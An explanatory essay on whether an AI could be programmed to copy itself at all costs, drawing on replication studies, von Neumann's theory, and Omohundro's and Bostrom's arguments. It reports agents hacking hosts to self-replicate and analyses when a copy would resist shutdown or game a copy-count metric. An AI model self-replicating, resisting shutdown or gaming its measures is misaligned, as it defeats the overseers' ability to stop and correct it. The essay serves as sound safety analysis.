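# Could an AI be programmed to copy itself at all costs, and what would that require?

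## What it would mean to program an AI to copy itself at all costs

In computing, a system self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself that can go on to make more copies. Programs have done this for decades, and one that copies itself until something stops it is fairly easy to write. In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris released a famous early worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help), which Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* describes as an internet-wide disaster. Researchers have also kept populations of self-copying programs in simulated worlds, where the programs evolve by natural selection, as Hintze notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026).

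An intelligent agent that puts copying before every other aim is different and harder to build. In laboratory tests, researchers have told capable AI models to copy themselves, and some have done so. It is much less clear whether anyone can make copying the overriding aim of such a system, so that it keeps pursuing that aim over time despite obstacles and contrary orders. It is also unclear how long the copies could keep finding machines to run on while people tried to remove them.

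### The parts of an agent

Most current AI agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Running the model to get output is called inference, and the machine it runs on is the host. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Companies with closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model.

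A language model by itself only answers prompts. It doesn't run in a loop or carry memory from one call to the next, so it is not yet an agent by the definition in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). To be an agent, it also needs a harness, the software around the model. The harness writes the prompt, passes it to the model, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply calls for (such as running a command or opening a web page), adds the result to the prompt and starts again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. In Anthropic's coding agent, for example, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness, a division that *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes from Anthropic's documentation.

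It matters whether the goal is in the model's weights or in the text the model is given. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built four test agents at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Each agent's harness sent the model a description of its task at the start and again at every step, along with a record of its actions so far. The goal was a sentence or two of text, and if that text had been different, the model would have worked on something else with the same weights.

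### What could count as a copy

The simplest thing to copy is the weight file. A model cannot normally read its own weights, but an agent with access to the file can duplicate it. Hintze describes this as the way for a language model to reproduce that is exact and needs few resources, and also tests slower ways in which a parent trains its offspring afresh. But a weight file does nothing on its own. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a stricter standard for self-replication, requiring the agent to deploy weights, application code and runtime environment on another machine as a complete working system, without human supervision. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) likewise require the transfer of prompts, weights and harness. For the largest model whose weights they used, that meant moving about 119 gigabytes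 to a machine with enough graphics processors to run it.

A copy can also be much smaller. Some agents get their character from a few text files that hold their instructions, personality and memories, and they run on a model hosted by someone else. Those files can be smaller than a photograph. An agent that puts them on a new machine and starts a harness there has made another agent like itself, as long as the model's owner keeps serving the model.

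| What moves | What the copy must find in place | Does an aim written in the prompt travel with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | A harness, inference software, suitable processors | No |
| Weights, harness and prompts | Suitable processors, storage, power | Yes |
| Text files only | A harness and access to someone else's model | Yes, though the model's owner can cut it off |

Programming an AI to copy itself requires choosing what to copy. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this choice "the copying problem". One can duplicate the weights, the weights with the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator sets), or the whole conversation up to that point. If the goal of copying is in the prompt, a copy of the weights alone is an idle model with no tendency to copy anything. In Air and colleagues' chain experiment, the agent forwarded the original prompt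 to each new replica and launched it. Without that step, the chain would presumably have ended at the first copy.

An agent that runs on a closed model such as Claude or GPT has no access to its own weights, so Air and colleagues gave these agents the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, to install instead. The agents broke into machines and set up Qwen on them. This is good evidence of skill at installing a model, but it is *self*-replication only in a loose sense, because the agents copied a different model from the one they ran on.

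Agents often start extra instances of themselves to divide up a job, and *From Text to Life* (2024) treats this as an early form of self-replication. These instances usually disappear when the job ends and cannot multiply on their own, so they do not count as self-replication in the strict sense.

A program that needs other people's hardware, electricity and software still seems to count as replicating itself. Hintze argues that no known replicator copies itself without outside help. Viruses borrow the whole machinery of the cell, humans need a mate and certain amino acids from food, and self-copying programs need an interpreter to run them. Dependence on outside supplies affects how easily someone could cut a program off much more than whether it counts as a replicator.

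### Three senses of "programmed"

In the oldest sense, programming a machine means writing out its steps, and a conventional worm is programmed this way. Copying is hardly a goal for it, since its code does nothing that could compete with copying. Its behaviour is dependable but brittle. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional worms relied on vulnerabilities their makers had chosen beforehand, so patching those vulnerabilities could stop them.

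Another way to "program" a trained model is to tell it what to do. This takes no further training and very little expertise. The agent can then work out its own steps and change them when they fail, which fixed code cannot do. But the model's existing training can lead it to refuse, and the same agent may comply with an instruction one time and refuse it the next. Air and colleagues saw Qwen models frequently refuse the task as unauthorised access. The METR testers also met refusals, and overrode them because they wanted to measure the agents' ability rather than their willingness.

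The remaining sense is probably what people have in mind when they picture an AI that "wants" to copy itself. A developer rewards copying during training until the tendency is encoded in the weights, so that it needs no prompt and is present in every copy of the file. This would be the most durable arrangement if it worked. But training rewards behaviour, and the developer has to infer what the model ends up aiming at. Arbel and colleagues write that an AI's aims come out of pretraining, later training, prompts and accumulated memories that no human fully controls. They add that anyone with the weights can inspect billions of numbers, but hardly anybody knows what the numbers mean. A model rewarded for copying itself in a test environment might have learned to copy itself, to satisfy the test, or to move files. Researchers call the general problem goal misgeneralisation, in which a system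 behaves as intended in training but pursues something else in a new setting.

Every ordinary harness already combines these methods, because it is fixed code that keeps an instruction in a trained model's context. A builder could therefore use all of them at once. This would make the goal harder to lose by accident, but the model still might not act on it.

### Copying as an end, as a means and as an order

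Copying itself could be an agent's top objective, the aim it puts before all others when they conflict. It could also be an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Or the agent might copy itself merely because someone told it to.

Most writing on AI risk treats copying as a means to some other goal. Arbel and colleagues explain that an AI that copies its weights out of its developer's reach can go on pursuing whatever goal it has. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) classes self-replication under instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested a mundane version by giving agents the job of balancing the load on a computing service, where extra copies are useful, and looking at whether they would replicate.

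From outside, all of these agents can look alike until circumstances change. A load-balancing agent has no reason to make copies once traffic falls, and an agent under orders has none once the order is completed or withdrawn. An agent with copying as its top objective would count every missed copy as a loss, whatever else was going well. A single successful run therefore cannot show which sort of agent produced it. Air and colleagues separate propensity (whether a system seeks to replicate) from capability (whether it can), measure only capability, and write that current systems "may not yet possess persistent motivations to self-replicate."

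If a builder wants an AI to copy itself, the main question is whether the builder could make that aim last. Whether an AI would come to seek copies unprompted matters much less. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews only losses of control that no human intended, and much of the literature has the same limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does mention that people might deliberately release highly agentic systems.

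### What "at all costs" adds

Suppose a builder wanted plenty of copies, within reason. Write N for the number of working copies and H for the harm that they do to hosts, owners and everyone else. The builder might have the agent maximise

min(N, K) − λH

until some date T. Here K is a cap, beyond which more copies earn nothing, and λ says how many copies the agent should give up to avoid a unit of harm. "At all costs" removes the cap, removes the date and sets λ to zero. Any other aim the agent has, such as doing useful work, can then only break ties between plans that yield equally many copies. Under uncertainty even that role nearly vanishes, because almost every action shifts the expected number of copies a little.

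The literature describes parts of this behaviour without using the phrase "at all costs". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns of agents that ignore resource quotas and instructions against proliferation, and crowd out other services as they spread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "rogue replication", in which agents form a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task and keeps running without anyone's authorisation. An organisation that deployed self-copying agents with no stopping rule would see this happen.

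An agent that gives harm no weight does not necessarily seek it, and might even avoid it to protect its own copying. A crashed host runs no copies, and too many copies may prompt people to remove them. How much the agent held back would depend on when N is counted. An agent that maximised copies by tomorrow could wreck its hosts, while one that maximised copies ten years from now might treat them rather well. "At all costs" also describes only how the agent ranks its aims, not whether it can achieve them.

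Uuk and colleagues call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend, and they hold that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable. But an AI programmed to copy itself at all costs could do exactly what its developers asked and still resist if they changed their minds and tried to stop it, because stopping was never part of its objective. Whether it counts as aligned depends on whether we judge it by the developers' original intention or their later one.

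### An ability and a goal

The established term in this field is "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. Kinniment and colleagues define it as a system's ability to do four things by itself: make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install its weights and harness on new systems and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. The system doesn't have to be able to steal its own weights from its developer, because they wanted the definition to cover weights that have already leaked. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Anthropic's variant puts more emphasis on offence and includes exploiting software flaws and deceiving humans.

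ARA is an ability that a system could have without ever copying itself, and a system could also have the goal of copying itself while lacking the ability. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, lists ARA under capabilities and states that loss of control would also require a propensity. For an agent built to copy itself at all costs, capability and propensity can be divided further into four requirements.

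To give an AI this goal, someone must define what counts as a copy. The instruction "Make copies of yourself" does not specify whether a compressed version of the weights counts, or a retrained one, or the same prompt on a different model. Arbel and colleagues note that an agent's goals may be indexical, meaning tied to the agent itself, just as a climber who wants to reach a summit is not satisfied when a friend gets there. An agent with such goals might treat its copies as strangers.

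The system must then keep the goal through long tasks, contrary instructions and further training, and pass it on to its copies. If the goal disappears after three generations, the lineage no longer counts as an AI that copies itself at all costs, however many copies it has produced.

The AI must be able to copy itself, and the evidence on whether AI systems can do this has changed quickly. Uuk and colleagues reviewed systems available up to mid-2025, found two studies of autonomous replication with conflicting results, and rated the evidence "speculative". By May 2026, Air and colleagues had shown open-weight models completing the whole process against deliberately weak targets. In October, Anthropic warned that small models might be months from doing so on household devices, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

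Finally, the copies need resources they can keep when people try to stop them. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built a set of tests called RepliBench, divide autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, setting up on new computing power, and persisting there for long periods. Obtaining resources and persisting depend largely on who owns suitable machines, how well the owners guard them, what they charge, and how soon they notice an unauthorized copy.

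## What theory says about machines that copy themselves and about copying as a goal

In the early 1940s nobody had shown that a machine could copy itself, even in principle. The mathematician John von Neumann explained the difficulty and a way around it in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods they have become more complex. But a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the other machine, plus the equipment to read and follow it. That would make the maker more complicated than its product, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

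A machine that builds a copy of *itself* seems to face an even harder problem. It has to carry a description of itself, but the description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir with many loose parts of about a dozen kinds floating in it. The machine's constructor, A, takes a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts. Its copier, B, duplicates any description without building what it describes. Its controller, C, starts A and B at the right moments.

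Call these components together D. Write out a description of D, called I(D), and put it inside D. The combined machine, E, then reproduces like this:

1. The controller has the constructor read I(D) and build a new D, which has no description inside it yet.
2. The controller has the copier duplicate I(D), and inserts the duplicate into the new D.
3. The controller cuts the new machine loose. It consists of D with I(D) inside, so it is another E and can repeat the process.

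The endless regress never starts, because I(D) describes only D, not itself, and the offspring gets its description by duplication. Von Neumann also pointed out that the argument isn't circular, because D can exist before anyone writes I(D), and adding I(D) does not change D.

The machine uses the same description twice, first as instructions to carry out and then as material to copy. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, identify this double use as the key to avoiding the paradox. They also report that biologists later found the same arrangement in living cells, where DNA holds the description, ribosomes do roughly the constructor's work, and an enzyme called DNA polymerase does the copier's. The match is incomplete because cells contain much more than these parts.

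Replacing I(D) with a description of both D and another machine F means that every offspring will include an F as well. F could be anything the constructor can build, so the logic doesn't rule out a self-copying machine that is also intelligent. Von Neumann noticed that a random change in the part of the description that covers D usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce, while a change in the part that covers F leaves reproduction intact, and later generations inherit the altered F.

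Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only make simpler machines, while those above it can make machines as complex as themselves or more so. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts. That was probably far too high for copying alone, because his constructor could build any machine made of the available parts. Freitas and Merkle cite Barry McMullin's remark that such universality is absurd overkill if one simply wants self-replication.

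Nobody ran a complete version of von Neumann's design for almost fifty years. In 1995 Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published one for a slightly extended form of von Neumann's cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell changes state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. The machine's body took up 6,329 cells and its description 145,315. It needed about 63 billion steps to copy itself once, which would have taken two years at 1,000 steps a second. Better simulation methods have since cut this to minutes.

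### Programs that print themselves

In 1938, ten years before von Neumann's lecture, Stephen Kleene proved a similar result about programs, called the recursion theorem. For any computable procedure that takes the text of a program as one of its inputs, some program behaves exactly as if it had run that procedure on its own text. In symbols, for every computable procedure f(x, y) there is a program e that, given any input y, computes f(e, y). The program doesn't have to read its own text from a file, because it can rebuild that text from what it already contains.

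If f is the procedure "print x", the theorem yields a program that prints its own text and does nothing else. Programmers call such a program a quine and write them for fun. The trick works in English too:

> Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Following the instruction produces exactly the text above. The sentence outside the quotation marks is the instruction and the one inside is the material to copy, which makes this a small example of von Neumann's double use.

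The theorem covers every computable procedure, so a program could print itself and then play chess, or check whether some other text matches its own. But the copy it prints is text, which does nothing until a machine runs it. The theorem doesn't establish whether the program can find such a machine, or whether it has anything one could call an aim.

### What the surroundings supply

Von Neumann's machine had an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, and his first design ignored energy. He warned that if the parts were as capable as whole organisms, the definition of a part would remove the problem of explaining how a machine copies itself.

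A growing crystal adds more of the same pattern to itself, but physical laws account for nearly all of the copying, and von Neumann thought nobody would want to call it self-reproducing. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of the field, separates trivial from non-trivial self-replication for a similar reason. In some cellular automata, the rule of the grid copies any pattern, even random specks, so the copying is due to the rule and not the pattern.

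Tim Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* describes self-reproduction on two scales. One measures how much of the copying process the replicator itself encodes and how much it leaves to its environment. The other measures how many different variants it could pass on. Von Neumann cared more about variants. To avoid counting crystals as replicators, he suggested requiring that a replicator can undergo changes that its offspring inherit.

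An AI system made of files relies on its environment for much of the work of copying itself. The table lists the parts of von Neumann's machine with their nearest equivalents in a cell and in an AI system. The cell's parts come from Freitas and Merkle.

| Von Neumann's machine | Living cell | Self-printing program | Agent with access to its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | DNA | The quoted text | Files that hold the weights, harness and prompts |
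| Copier | DNA polymerase | The print instruction | The operating system's ordinary copy command |
| Constructor | Ribosomes and supporting machinery | The interpreter that runs the printed text | Software that loads the files and runs them on a host |
| Controller | Molecules that switch genes on and off | The order of the instructions | The model and harness, choosing and taking actions |
| Loose parts | Nutrients | Memory and computing time | Storage, processors, network links, electricity |

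Any suitable computer already comes with the copier and most of the constructor, so the agent needs only access to its files, somewhere to put them, and enough skill to get them running. It doesn't need to understand its own weights, because the copy command duplicates a file byte by byte without interpreting it. It also doesn't need von Neumann's trick, because it never has to build a machine from a description of that machine.

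Copying is much harder for a model that cannot access its weight file. Hintze made small language models reproduce in that situation by giving each one a short text that serves as its genome. Software around the model runs the text as a program that trains a new model. The new model also trains on this text, so it learns to recite it when prompted. This is the same double use described earlier, and every generation requires a full training run.

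Von Neumann and Kleene showed that self-copying is possible in principle. The objection that it is impossible was already weak for an AI that can access its own files. The practical obstacles are access, skill and finding machines to run the copies, and no theorem shows whether an AI can overcome them.

### Whether a clever system could have such a crude goal

Von Neumann's machine copies itself because its parts allow it to do nothing else. An intelligent agent can do many things, so it will copy itself only if it prefers copying to its other options. Some people doubt that a truly intelligent system would keep pursuing such a pointless goal.

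Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His examples include an agent that only counts the grains of sand on one island and another that calculates digits of pi for ever. By the same reasoning, an agent could in principle have copying itself as its only final goal.

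The main philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that filling the world with copies of itself is worthless or wrong, and would stop. Bostrom replies that if David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, learning a moral truth would not change what the agent does unless it already had a suitable desire. If Hume was wrong, he adds, the agent might still have another desire strong enough to override the truth it had learned. And even if moral facts would move any fully rational agent, an agent could be superb at planning without being fully rational.

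Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, an AI programmed to copy itself could plan well even if philosophers considered its goal irrational, and its danger or usefulness would come from that planning.

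Bostrom lists limits to the thesis. A very simple system might not be able to hold a complicated goal. A conventional worm, for example, copies itself without representing anything like "the number of working copies next March". Some goals would also lead a mind to make itself less intelligent, such as an urgent wish to be stupid. Copying could be a mild case of this if smaller, less intelligent copies take fewer resources to make.

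Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, first as idealised mathematical agents too impractical to build, and then as physically possible ones. This version is hard to reject but of limited help to a builder. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

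He does think simple goals would be easier to install than human values. This is less obviously right for language models, though it may have been a natural assumption in 2012, when people pictured a programmer writing the goal down as a formula. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before anyone gives them a task, and a single-minded aim would have to displace many of the habits they learned from it. The orthogonality thesis shows at most that a highly intelligent system could have such an aim.

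### Two ways to count copies

A builder who could install any goal that can be written as a formula would still have to choose the formula. Two natural choices are to maximise the number of copies running on a set date and to maximise the number of copies ever made. These goals sound similar but can lead to opposite behaviour.

Imagine an agent that starts as a single copy and can follow either of two policies. Under the fast policy the population doubles every day for 10 days and reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies. That overloads the hosts, and every copy stops. Under the slow policy the population grows by 5% a day for 100 days, never overloads anything, and reaches 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. (The slow figures are averages, so fractions are allowed.)

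| Measure | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running on day 10, just before the overload | 1,024 | 1.6 |
| Copies running on day 100 | 0 | 131 |
| New copies made by day 100 | 1,023 | 130 |
| Copy-days by day 100 (one copy running for one day) | 2,047 | 2,610 |

An agent that maximises the number of copies running on day 100 should choose the slow policy. If the set date is day 10 instead, it should choose the fast one. An agent that maximises the number of copies ever made should also choose the fast policy, and the extinction of the whole population does not lower its score because copies already made still count. The slow policy is slightly better for an agent that maximises copy-days, the total number of days that all copies run.

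An agent that could choose among more than two policies would do better than either of these. If it knew that the hosts could carry 512 copies but not 1,024, it might double for nine days and then stop at 512. The damage it did would then depend on how well it could estimate the limit.

When outcomes are uncertain, the set-date formula can favour a policy that will probably wipe out every copy. Suppose the fast policy has an 87% chance of causing an overload that destroys all the copies and a 13% chance of leaving all 1,024 running on day 100. The expected number of copies is then about 133, slightly more than the slow policy delivers for certain, so an agent that maximises the expected count would choose the fast policy. Copying at all costs is therefore a different goal from surviving at all costs, and a builder who wanted a lasting population would have to add a penalty for extinction.

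Without a date, "copies running" has no single value to maximise, because the number changes over time. The total ever made may have no upper limit, in which case any two policies that keep making copies for ever tie at infinity. Even in the example above, the ranking by total depends on when counting stops. If the slow policy could continue at 5% a day, it would pass the fast policy's total after about 142 days. An agent meant never to stop therefore needs some rule for weighing copies now against copies later.

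The total-ever-made formula also has a loophole that would let an agent score highly without spreading to other machines, even if its designer wanted it to spread. The agent could repeatedly make a copy on its own machine, start it and delete it. At one copy a minute, it would make 1,440 in a day, more than the fast policy makes before it collapses.

### What would still need defining

Both formulas count copies, but neither defines a copy. A strict test would accept only files identical to the parent's, byte for byte. This is easy to check, and Kleene's theorem shows that a program can compare files with its own text without an infinite regress. But the test would reject a compressed version that behaves almost identically, and it would accept a file that nobody ever runs. Testing behaviour would avoid both faults, but a standard result in the theory of computation is that no general procedure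 can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. A builder would have to settle for a sample of tests, and the agent could make copies that pass those tests and do little else.

Hintze counts only viable offspring, meaning those that can themselves reproduce. This excludes idle files, but it favours stripped-down copies. In von Neumann's terms, a replicator needs only the copying machinery D, and everything else about an agent is F. If a machine without F counts as much as one with it and takes fewer resources to make, an agent that maximises the count should drop F, including its own intelligence, as soon as it judges that plain copying would be enough. Experiments with evolving programs have produced such stripped-down replicators without anyone planning them.

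Requiring copies to be as capable as the parent would block this. It would also rule out most ways of fitting a copy onto a smaller machine, which would slow the spread.

The wording of the goal also affects whether the copies would work together, assuming they act on the goal as specified. Suppose each agent aims to maximize the number of copies descended from *itself*. Once a parent has made two copies, neither is descended from the other, so they compete from the start. If one free host remains, each gains by taking it and loses nothing if the other goes without. If the goal were instead to maximize the total number of copies in the family, it would not matter to either copy which one took the host.

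It is also hard for an agent to know how many copies of itself exist. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess robot with an internal register that records its wins. If its goal is to make the register as large as possible, it can raise the number without playing. His remedy is to state the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. For a copying agent, that means running copies, not entries in a log. Still, an agent with copies on many machines would know of them mostly through messages, which can be late, lost or false.

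### Whether the goal would bring other goals with it

Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave the best-known argument that an agent with almost any goal will also seek power and protect itself. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. It tries to get more computing power because that would help it win. It resists being switched off because it couldn't win then, and it guards its goal because with a different goal it would play less chess. It also breaks into other machines and copies itself.

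The argument assumes that the agent behaves like a rational maximiser, with consistent preferences and a plan for satisfying them. Omohundro expects capable systems to become more like this over time, because inconsistency wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that rarely meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to remove them all. Language-model agents that comply with an instruction on one run and refuse it on the next fall short of Omohundro's ideal, so his conclusions apply to them only loosely.

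In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin accepts for the sake of argument that intelligent agents could have any goal, and asks whether the alarming conclusions follow. He says Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence requires an account of what it is to *promote* a goal, and examines whether the existing accounts can support it. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, and on another, if it makes the world fit the goal better. For an agent whose goal is measured in copies, it is fairly clear that an action promotes the goal if it raises the expected number of copies. That makes Omohundro's claims easier to check one at a time.

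**Resources.** His case is strongest here. A chess robot needs computing power to play better, but beyond some point extra power hardly matters. Every additional copy of an AI takes up memory and processor time, so an agent that wants more copies wants more hosts almost by definition. Limiting the number of copies would weaken this incentive but might not end it. Bostrom imagines an agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips, which keeps acquiring resources so that it can check repeatedly that there are 32. The agent stops only if checking has some drawback or if it has something better to do.

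An agent that wants hosts won't necessarily go after every one. Bostrom notes that gaining resources may not be worth the effort for an agent with no easy way to get them, and that rivals may already hold the valuable ones. A copying agent with weak skills might do best to look after the few machines it has.

Omohundro argues that a system will resist changes to its goal, because a future self with a different goal won't pursue its present one. As exceptions, he says a system might delete part of its goal to save storage space, or adopt a desire for revenge to deter attackers. He later added, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals, and that a defeated one might prefer a partial change to destruction.

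These exceptions could matter a lot for an agent that wants copies, because people willingly install useful and harmless models, sometimes in great numbers. Suppose an agent expects to make 131 copies on its own, and its owners offer to run 10,000 copies of it once they have trained out the copying goal. If the altered models count as copies, the agent should accept, since giving up the goal is the best way to achieve it. If a copy has to share the goal, the agent should refuse, because the offer would produce no copies. So Omohundro's prediction that agents will protect their goals holds for a copying agent only if the definition of a copy includes the goal.

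The chess robot resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off. This reasoning assumes there is only one robot. Bostrom points out that software able to copy itself need not put much value on any particular running copy. Omohundro agrees that losing one copy among many is less of a disaster, but thinks each copy will still usually protect itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment.

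Suppose 131 copies are running and someone is about to switch off one of them. If it gives in, 130 remain. If it resists, all 131 survive unless the struggle alerts people to the rest, who then remove every copy. If the probability of that is r, resisting leaves an expected 131(1 − r) copies, which is more than 130 only when r is below 1/131, or about 0.8%. A copy trying to maximize the number of copies should therefore usually accept shutdown when the population is large. With only one copy in existence, giving in leaves none and resisting can hardly do worse. The incentive to resist is therefore strongest at the start, when the builder is most likely to want to correct a mistake, and it returns whenever people threaten the whole population at once. Researchers have separately tested how today's models react to shutdown.

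Omohundro's argument therefore partly holds. A capable, consistent agent that valued copies above everything would seek hosts to run them on and resist any serious attempt to eliminate them all. Whether it would defend a single copy or its own goal would depend on exactly how that goal was worded, which most discussions don't specify.

### If nobody builds the drive in

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that machines will not develop a will to survive, and would protect themselves only if someone built that behaviour in. They say people who fear otherwise confuse intelligence with dominance. Humans have both because natural selection gave their ancestors both. In their view, AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever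 goals people set.

Omohundro could reply that his robot has no instincts either, and resists the off switch only because it can't play chess while it is off. The two sides would still disagree about whether real systems will pursue their goals so relentlessly. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a university research blog, traces this disagreement to Omohundro's premise that the goal always justifies the means. Ordinary software works within limits that its designers set, and a designer can give an AI several aims that limit one another.

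If an AI is programmed to copy itself at all costs, someone has built in the drive, along with an instruction that the goal justifies the means. Zador and LeCun's main point is not reassuring in this case and, if anything, supports the opposite view, because an intelligence that can serve any goal can serve this one. They expect people to turn AI into weapons, but say that even in the worst case the robots "will remain under our command", which is harder to accept when the command was to keep copying whatever happens.

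Their argument from evolution is also limited to systems that engineers train and deploy. If programs make copies that differ from one another, and some variants leave more copies than others, natural selection favours certain traits without anyone choosing them. This doesn't happen with exact copies of a weight file, because they don't vary.

Nanotechnology researchers had a similar argument about accident and intention some years earlier. In the 1980s, K. Eric Drexler warned about microscopic machines that might reproduce out of control and consume everything around them, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Drexler (2004) complains in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that talk of runaway replicators had hampered public debate and drawn attention away from more serious issues. He and Chris Phoenix had just argued in the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that manufacturers had no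 need of self-replicating machines, because systems that do not replicate would be simpler and more efficient. A factory that is fixed in place and cannot gather its own raw materials will not start reproducing out of control by accident.

Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone might build a dangerous replicator on purpose. They thought that this would be very difficult, that people would have little incentive to try, and that anyone who wanted to do harm would find other weapons easier to make. They also favoured banning such machines.

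The argument about accidents carries over to AI. A company that wants a thousand instances of a model can start them itself, and gains nothing from a model that copies itself against the company's wishes. Accidental release of an AI that copies itself at all costs therefore seems unlikely, for much the same reason that accidental grey goo did. The claim about difficulty applies less well. A builder of grey goo would have had to invent a machine that could live off the natural environment, whereas a self-copying AI needs computers, and billions of connected computers already exist. Incentives are harder to judge. Criminals have used self-spreading programs for decades, but a program that kept copying itself against its owner's orders would be a poor tool even for them.

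## What evolves when copying is the only thing rewarded

Natural selection can change a population of varied replicators even if none of them has aims. Researchers have set up such populations in test tubes and in computers, selecting only for leaving copies. Their results bear on what would happen to a self-copying AI's other abilities over many generations, and on whether AI systems could come to spread themselves without anyone programming them to.

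### Spiegelman's RNA

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. An enzyme called a replicase copies the RNA. The RNA can multiply without a bacterium in a test tube that contains this enzyme and the right building blocks. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to the molecules if all they had to do was multiply as fast as possible.

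They let the RNA multiply for 20 minutes, moved a drop to a fresh tube, and repeated this for 74 transfers. They later cut the time in each tube to five minutes, which favoured whichever molecules the enzyme finished first. After the fourth transfer the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th it had lost 83% of its length. Measured by the amount of RNA made, the short version grew 2.6 times as fast as the original. Each molecule was only 17% as long, so the number of new molecules grew about 15 times as fast (2.6 ÷ 0.17).

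The lost stretches included instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the replicase. Neither was useful in a tube where the experimenters supplied the enzyme, and longer molecules took longer to copy. The RNA still needed the sequence by which the replicase recognises it. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, it kept that sequence and lost all its genes. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA was not strictly *self*-replicating, since the enzyme did the copying.

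Selection for copying can also produce new traits. When Spiegelman's group added a little ethidium bromide, which hinders the replicase, the RNA acquired three mutations within 25 transfers and became more resistant to the chemical.

### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, tried much the same thing with software. He wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and released it into Tierra, a simulated computer with room for about 60,000 instructions. Once the memory was 80% full, the system began deleting programs, generally starting with the oldest but removing those that made errors sooner. It also flipped bits at random, so offspring sometimes differed from their parents.

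Parasites and defences against them evolved in Tierra without Ray designing them. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. In one case, a single flipped bit made a program miscalculate where it ended, so its offspring received only the first 45 instructions, which did not include the copying routine. But programs could run each other's code, so the short program reproduced by running its neighbours' copying routine. It did better than its hosts until they became scarce, after which most of the parasites died and the hosts recovered. In other runs, programs evolved resistance to parasites, and parasites then evolved ways around it. Some programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct.

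The shortest evolved program that could still copy itself had 22 instructions. It took 146 processor steps to make a copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor.

This shrinking depended on how Ray divided processor time. When every program got equal turns, short programs finished more copies. When he made the turns proportional to length, being short brought no direct advantage. In those runs the programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time, then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800. In one run that favoured large programs, they passed 23,000 instructions. Selection for copying therefore shortens a replicator only if extra length makes copying slower or makes it take more resources. Size does make copying harder for an AI that has to send 119 gigabytes to each new host.

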